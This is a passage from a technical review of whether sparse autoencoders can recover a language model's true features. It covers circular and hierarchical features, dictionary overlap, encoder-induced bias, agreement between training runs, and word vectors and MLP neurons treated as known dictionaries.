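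Quantities that vary continuously around a circle need more directions. We need 32 directions to represent every point to within 10% using one active direction, and neighbouring directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A large dictionary can therefore contain many near-duplicates that together describe one feature. Nelson and colleagues picture sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as covering a curved surface with flat patches.

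Chris Olah of Anthropic argued in a 2024 research note that circular features are compatible with the linear representation hypothesis. In his view, the hypothesis concerns how features add and scale, and does not limit each feature to one dimension. For recovery, this means replacing single directions with small subspaces, which may differ in size. The guarantees for groups of overlapping features then apply if the subspaces are known and overlap little. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) contrast features that need one direction, such as truth, with the days of the week, which need two, and refusal, for which other researchers have found several. They argue that a TopK autoencoder handles this mixture badly because it uses the same number of active features for every input.

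Small recurrent networks trained to copy sequences are a more serious exception than the circular features, which only rule out the claim that every feature is a single direction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* cites work by Csordás and colleagues, who found "onion-like" representations in these networks, where the size of a vector carries information that its direction does not. No dictionary of directions or planes describes such a code well. If language models use this code widely, the sparse linear model fails altogether, but the evidence comes from a toy task.

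### How many features are active

We can't infer how many features a model uses from an autoencoder's sparsity, because whoever trains the autoencoder sets that sparsity. *Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) allows 20 active features out of 65,536 in Gemma-2-2B, while some of the autoencoders described earlier allow 320 out of about 16,000.

A better test is whether a sparse code fits the activations. Nelson and colleagues trained their multistep autoencoder, with its overlap penalty, on activations from Pythia-160M, using the same dictionary size and sparsity as in their synthetic experiments.

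| Data | Squared length unexplained |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, independent directions | 0.1% |
| Synthetic, clustered directions | 4% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 12 | 14.8% |

The autoencoder fits data that are sums of 40 directions much better than it fits Pythia's activations, even though it was trained on about six times as many activations from Pythia. More than 40 features may be active at once in Pythia, the model may have more than 4,096 features, or part of each activation may not be sparse. Training may also have found a poor solution on Pythia's activations, so we can't tell from this comparison which explanation is right.

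In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear function of the activation predicts about half of an SAE's error vector, the part of the activation the SAE leaves unexplained, and more than 90% of the variation in that vector's length. The typical-case theorem for the Lasso assumes that noise is independent of the activation, so it doesn't cover these errors.

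The worst-case bounds hold for any kind of error, but the 41% error of the standard TopK autoencoder for Pythia is too large for them to be useful. If the restricted isometry constant δ₂ₖ were 0.5, two codes that both fit the activation to within this error could differ by 1.15 times the activation's length, about the length of the code itself.

Some learned features are dense, meaning here that they are active on more than 10% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that some of these features track a token's position in the text. When they removed the subspace that the dense features span from the activations and trained a new autoencoder, few new dense features appeared, so the density seems to come from the language model and not from a failure in training the autoencoder.

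A few dense features don't prevent recovery. If we know which features are always active, we can give them to the decoder as a correct initial guess. Each one then counts half as much as an ordinary active feature toward the limit in the coherence bound for partial support information. The evidence fits a model with a small dense part, a sparse part and a substantial remainder, and the theorems for exactly sparse codes describe only the sparse part.

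### Overlap in learned dictionaries

The eigenvalue measure that Nelson and colleagues computed on sets of 80 features equals s − 1 times the average squared cosine between pairs of feature directions, where s is the number of features in the set. This follows because the squared eigenvalues of the Gram matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, a fact also used in the proof of the Welch bound. For random directions in d dimensions, the average squared cosine is 1/d, so the measure is (2k − 1)/d = 79/768 ≈ 0.103 for k = 40.

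The value of 0.183 for the TopK autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M therefore means a typical cosine (the root of the average square) of about 0.048, compared with 0.036 for random directions. This seems a small difference, but an average can't tell us how the extra overlap is distributed:

- *Spread evenly.* Every pair overlaps slightly more than random directions do, and recovery hardly suffers.
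- *Concentrated in a few pairs.* Among the 80 features, six or seven pairs with a cosine of 0.7 would account for the whole excess. The restricted isometry constant would then be at least 0.7, close to the limit for basis pursuit.

On synthetic data with clustered directions, the same measure was about 0.23 for the best-fitting autoencoder. The value for Pythia's dictionary falls between those for the independent and clustered cases. This is consistent with groups of related features, but it doesn't establish that they exist.

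Miller and colleagues found that the directions of a Gemma-2-2B autoencoder don't become nearly perpendicular unless training penalizes their overlap. They fine-tuned four copies of the autoencoder on mathematics problems, each with a different weight on a penalty that sums the squared inner products of all pairs of directions. Overlap was greatest without the penalty and fell steadily as its weight increased. They then froze each dictionary, inserted the autoencoder into the language model and fine-tuned the model around it. Accuracy on a standard set of mathematics word problems did not fall significantly at any penalty weight.

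Lower overlap also made the features easier to edit separately. In one example, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for the name "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua". The model then wrote about Aquaman but still correctly calculated how many pages he writes in a year. This shows that a model can adapt to a less overlapping dictionary, at least for one kind of task. Because the fine-tuning changed the model, the result is not evidence that the original model's features were nearly perpendicular.

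Even a strong penalty of this kind would not guarantee low coherence. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, the average squared cosine can be at most about 4% lower than for random directions. The squared cosines of all pairs of random directions sum to about 930,000, and a pair with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.81. The penalty therefore does little to remove a few near-duplicates, although a single such pair is enough to limit the coherence certificate to one active feature.

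### Related features

Related features in language models are likely to have similar directions. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. In Gemma and Llama 3, they found that subtracting a broad concept's vector from a narrower concept's vector left a vector nearly perpendicular to the broad one. For example, the vector for "dog" is roughly the vector for "animal" plus a part perpendicular to it.

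How much overlap this implies depends on what we call a feature. Suppose the "animal" vector and the added parts for "dog" and "cat" are mutually perpendicular and equally long. These three parts don't overlap, but if we instead treat the complete vectors as the features, "dog" and "cat" both include the "animal" vector, and "dog" has a cosine of 0.71 with "animal" and 0.5 with "cat". The absorption example involved the same choice, between a "collie" direction perpendicular to "dog" and one at 45 degrees to it. Park and colleagues also measured angles after a linear transformation of the space, so directions that are perpendicular by their measure may not be perpendicular in the original activations.

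Features that often occur together can also share directions because it saves space. Prieto and colleagues (2026) found that interference between correlated features can be constructive, meaning that each feature helps a decoder to read the other. By our calculation, if two equally common features with correlation ρ share a single direction, the best linear readout explains a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of their variance. This is 50% with no correlation and 90% with a correlation of 0.8. A network with limited dimensions may therefore represent two features with a cosine of 1 between them, although no decoder can then separate them when only one is active.

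Milder overlap within a topic need not prevent recovery. Suppose every pair of directions in a topic has cosine a, and m of the topic's features are active. If we project an inactive direction from the topic onto the span of the active ones, the coefficients add up to

ma/(ma + 1 − a).

The sum is below 1 whenever a is below 1, so the exact recovery condition holds for this topic. With ten active features and a = 0.3, the sum is 0.81, and both basis pursuit and OMP recover the code, although the coherence certificate guarantees recovery for only up to two active features. The sum stays below 1 because the active directions overlap with each other as much as they do with the inactive one. If the inactive direction overlaps with them more than that, as "puppy" does with "dog" and "young", the condition can fail.

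If the third assumption means that no two features overlap strongly, circular features and hierarchies contradict it. Whether overlap is low enough for recovery on typical inputs depends on which features are active together.

### How the encoder affects measured overlap

Researchers have to estimate a model's features before they can measure how much those features overlap, and the standard method works best when there is little overlap. A one-pass autoencoder can therefore learn nearly perpendicular directions even if the true ones aren't.

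Take two true directions with a cosine of 0.5 and an encoder ReLU(Wᵀh) that uses the decoder's own directions.

1. With the true dictionary, when both features are active at strength 1, each reads as 1.5, because it picks up half of the other. The reconstruction is 1.5 times too long, so the error is 25% of the squared length.
2. Now replace the true directions with two perpendicular ones in the same plane, each 15 degrees further from the middle. They reconstruct both features together with no error.
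3. When only the first feature is active, the perpendicular directions read 0.97 and 0.26 and still reconstruct it exactly.

The wrong dictionary has lower reconstruction error, but it needs an extra small entry when one feature is active alone. A strong enough sparsity penalty could therefore give the correct dictionary the lower total loss. A separately learned encoder could also read both true features correctly in this example, but when there are more features than dimensions, no ReLU encoder can read all of them correctly.

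Experiments on real activations also show that the measured overlap depends on the method. Nelson and colleagues trained two autoencoders on Pythia-160M activations. Both allow strengths of either sign, and they differ only in whether training penalises overlap. The penalty lowered the eigenvalue measure to 0.114, while the unexplained squared length rose only from 17.7% to 17.9%. Two dictionaries with very different overlap fit the same activations almost equally well, so the fit is little help in choosing between them.

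The matching-pursuit autoencoder is a similar case, because the features in the dictionaries it learned from image models overlap more. These measurements don't come from large language models, but the argument doesn't depend on the type of data.

The choice of method can change what the features appear to represent. CLIP places images and captions in one space. When *From Flat to Hierarchical* applied standard autoencoders to both, most learned features responded almost only to images or almost only to captions, but many of the matching-pursuit features responded to both. From the standard autoencoders alone, we might conclude that CLIP keeps images and captions separate.

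Each encoder tends to find features with the geometry it can represent. Hindupur and colleagues trace this to the shape of the region in which each learned feature can be active. For ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so these encoders work best for features that a flat boundary can separate. TopK features compete with each other, so their regions depend on angle instead.

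A learned dictionary with little overlap is therefore weak evidence that the true features overlap little, because a one-pass autoencoder might produce one in either case. High overlap isn't conclusive either. Absorption can create a cosine of 0.71 between the learned directions of perpendicular features, and near-duplicates may be pieces of one circular feature. To tell how much the true features overlap, researchers need to know their directions from some other source.

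### Whether features occur in varied combinations

The data can determine a dictionary only if each feature occurs with different combinations of other features. One version of this condition, from the theorem about agreement between training runs, requires that for each feature there be two inputs that share that active feature and no others.

Ordinary correlation between features does not rule out pairs of inputs that share only one feature. If 40 of 4,096 features were active independently, two inputs that share a given feature would share no other about 69% of the time. Now suppose that each text has a topic with 100 features of its own and that half of the active features come from the topic. Two texts on the same topic that share one of its features would then share no other about 1% of the time. Autoencoders train on hundreds of millions of activations, so their training data would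 still contain many such pairs.

Strict implications between features are a more serious problem because more text does not remove them. A feature for a French verb ending occurs only with the feature for French, and a feature for a Python keyword occurs only with the feature for code. As with "dog" and "collie", the activations may determine the plane containing both directions but not the direction of the narrower feature within it.

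A single feature that is always active breaks the condition for every other feature. Suppose this feature has direction u and a strength that varies but stays well above zero. We can replace another direction w with w + cu for some small c and, whenever w is active, reduce the strength of u by c times the strength of w. This changes neither the activation nor the number of active features, so the data determine w only up to an added multiple of u. We can remove u from all the activations first, but this also removes the part of w that points along u. Features that are active on half of all tokens don't cause this problem, because they are absent from the other half.

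The variety of feature combinations is also hard to measure without relying on an encoder. In the image-model experiments of *From Flat to Hierarchical*, standard autoencoders kept activating similar groups of features together as the number of active features grew, while the matching-pursuit autoencoder found increasingly varied groups in the same activations. Still, some features in language clearly imply others without exception, so the condition fails for some features whichever encoder is right.

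### How far training runs agree

If all four assumptions held and training worked, separate runs should find the same dictionary. Nelson and colleagues trained several autoencoders of each kind on Pythia-160M with 40 active features and compared pairs of runs. They reported the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. For the standard TopK autoencoder this ratio was 0.40, so about 23 of the 40 active features matched. The table converts the other ratios the same way.

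| Autoencoder | Squared length unexplained | Eigenvalue measure | Average cosine between runs | Shared features, encoder | Shared features, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16.6% | 0.183 | 0.81 | 23 | 21 |
| TopK with either sign | 17.7% | 0.183 | 0.87 | 31 | 23 |
| Either sign, overlap penalty | 17.9% | 0.114 | 0.86 | 28 | 26 |
| Either sign, overlap penalty, multistep | 14.8% | 0.132 | 0.80 | 22 | 20 |

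An average cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and with that average, only a little over half of the active features matched.

Penalising overlap made the codes from OMP more consistent, as the theory predicts, but it made the encoder's own codes less consistent. The multistep encoder had the best agreement on synthetic data, but on Pythia it had the best reconstruction and the worst agreement. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions. Alternatively, Pythia's activations, unlike the synthetic data, may not have one dictionary that fits much better than all others.

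OMP was also less consistent between runs than the encoders were, which is the opposite of the results for one-pass autoencoders on synthetic data. Consistency alone doesn't show that the encoders are more accurate.

Larger autoencoders show similar instability. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The runs shared about 30% of their features. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than ReLU autoencoders did, even at the same sparsity.

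The features that sparse autoencoders learn become more consistent with more training data, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features with a strict one-to-one match rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to that of the full run, so it stops improving long before the features stabilize. They also prove that the features must eventually agree as data increase, assuming that the best dictionary is unique and that training finds it.

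Gerasimov and colleagues, as cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie together in small subspaces that don't change. We would expect this pattern if the data determine some planes but not the directions within them, as for circular features and strict implications. Recovering those subspaces may then be a more realistic goal than recovering each direction.

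### Word vectors as a known dictionary

In at least one case, researchers know the directions and can test recovery directly. In *A Compressed Sensing View of Unsupervised Text Embeddings, Bag-of-n-Grams, and LSTMs*, Arora, Khodak and colleagues (2018) represented a document as the sum of its word vectors. The dictionary W holds one vector for each word in the vocabulary, and the code x counts how often each word occurs. They then checked whether basis pursuit recovered the right words from the sum.

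Trained word vectors such as GloVe gave better recovery than random vectors of the same dimension. This is surprising because training places words with related meanings close together, so trained vectors overlap far more than random ones and have higher coherence. The result depends on using real documents. No theorem guarantees recovery for an arbitrary list of words, and a list of near-synonyms would be hard to recover.

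This is the clearest evidence that features can be recovered on natural text even when related ones overlap strongly. The calculation for directions within a topic shows why such overlap need not hurt recovery, but it doesn't explain why trained vectors do better than random ones. Arora and colleagues added up the vectors themselves, so each feature had a single direction and the codes were sparse by construction. A language model's activations may not have either property.

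### Neurons as a known dictionary

Neurons provide a second known dictionary. In most language models, each layer has an MLP block whose neurons each add a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The vectors are columns of a weight matrix and we can read the activations, so we know both W and x for the block's output.

If the neurons are themselves the features, researchers don't need an autoencoder to find them. Cammarata argues for this view and estimates that 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata also disputes the idea that networks store unrelated features together when they lack space. When Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, the neurons in smaller versions represented broader categories, such as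 all cars instead of particular types. A model that broadens its categories in this way might not have more features than dimensions.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic evidence from the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons output rather than what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the word "John" for two unrelated inputs, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

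Overlap is unavoidable in the residual stream even if every neuron has one clear meaning. Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 459,000 in total, and they all write to a space of 4,096 dimensions. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers, so it makes sense to treat them as one dictionary with 112 directions per dimension. Linsefors likewise argues that the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream, and that interference among the neurons would be too harmful.

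The neuron dictionary is also much less sparse than the theorems require. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations for each token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the increase in loss at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises about twentyfold.

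| Model | Dimensions | Neurons per layer | Neurons needed per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 2,048 | about 780 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5,376 | 21,504 | about 4,600 |

In the smallest model, more neurons are active than there are dimensions, so their activations can't be the sparsest code for the block's output. In the largest model, no dictionary can guarantee a unique code for more than 2,688 active features, and basis pursuit would usually fail above about 1,400 if the directions were random. Knowing the dictionary is therefore not enough to recover the neurons' activations from the block's output.

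This doesn't rule out a different dictionary with sparser codes, which is what sparse autoencoders look for. Researchers can also still read the neurons directly inside an MLP block, but later layers receive only the sum, plus everything the attention heads and earlier layers have added to it.
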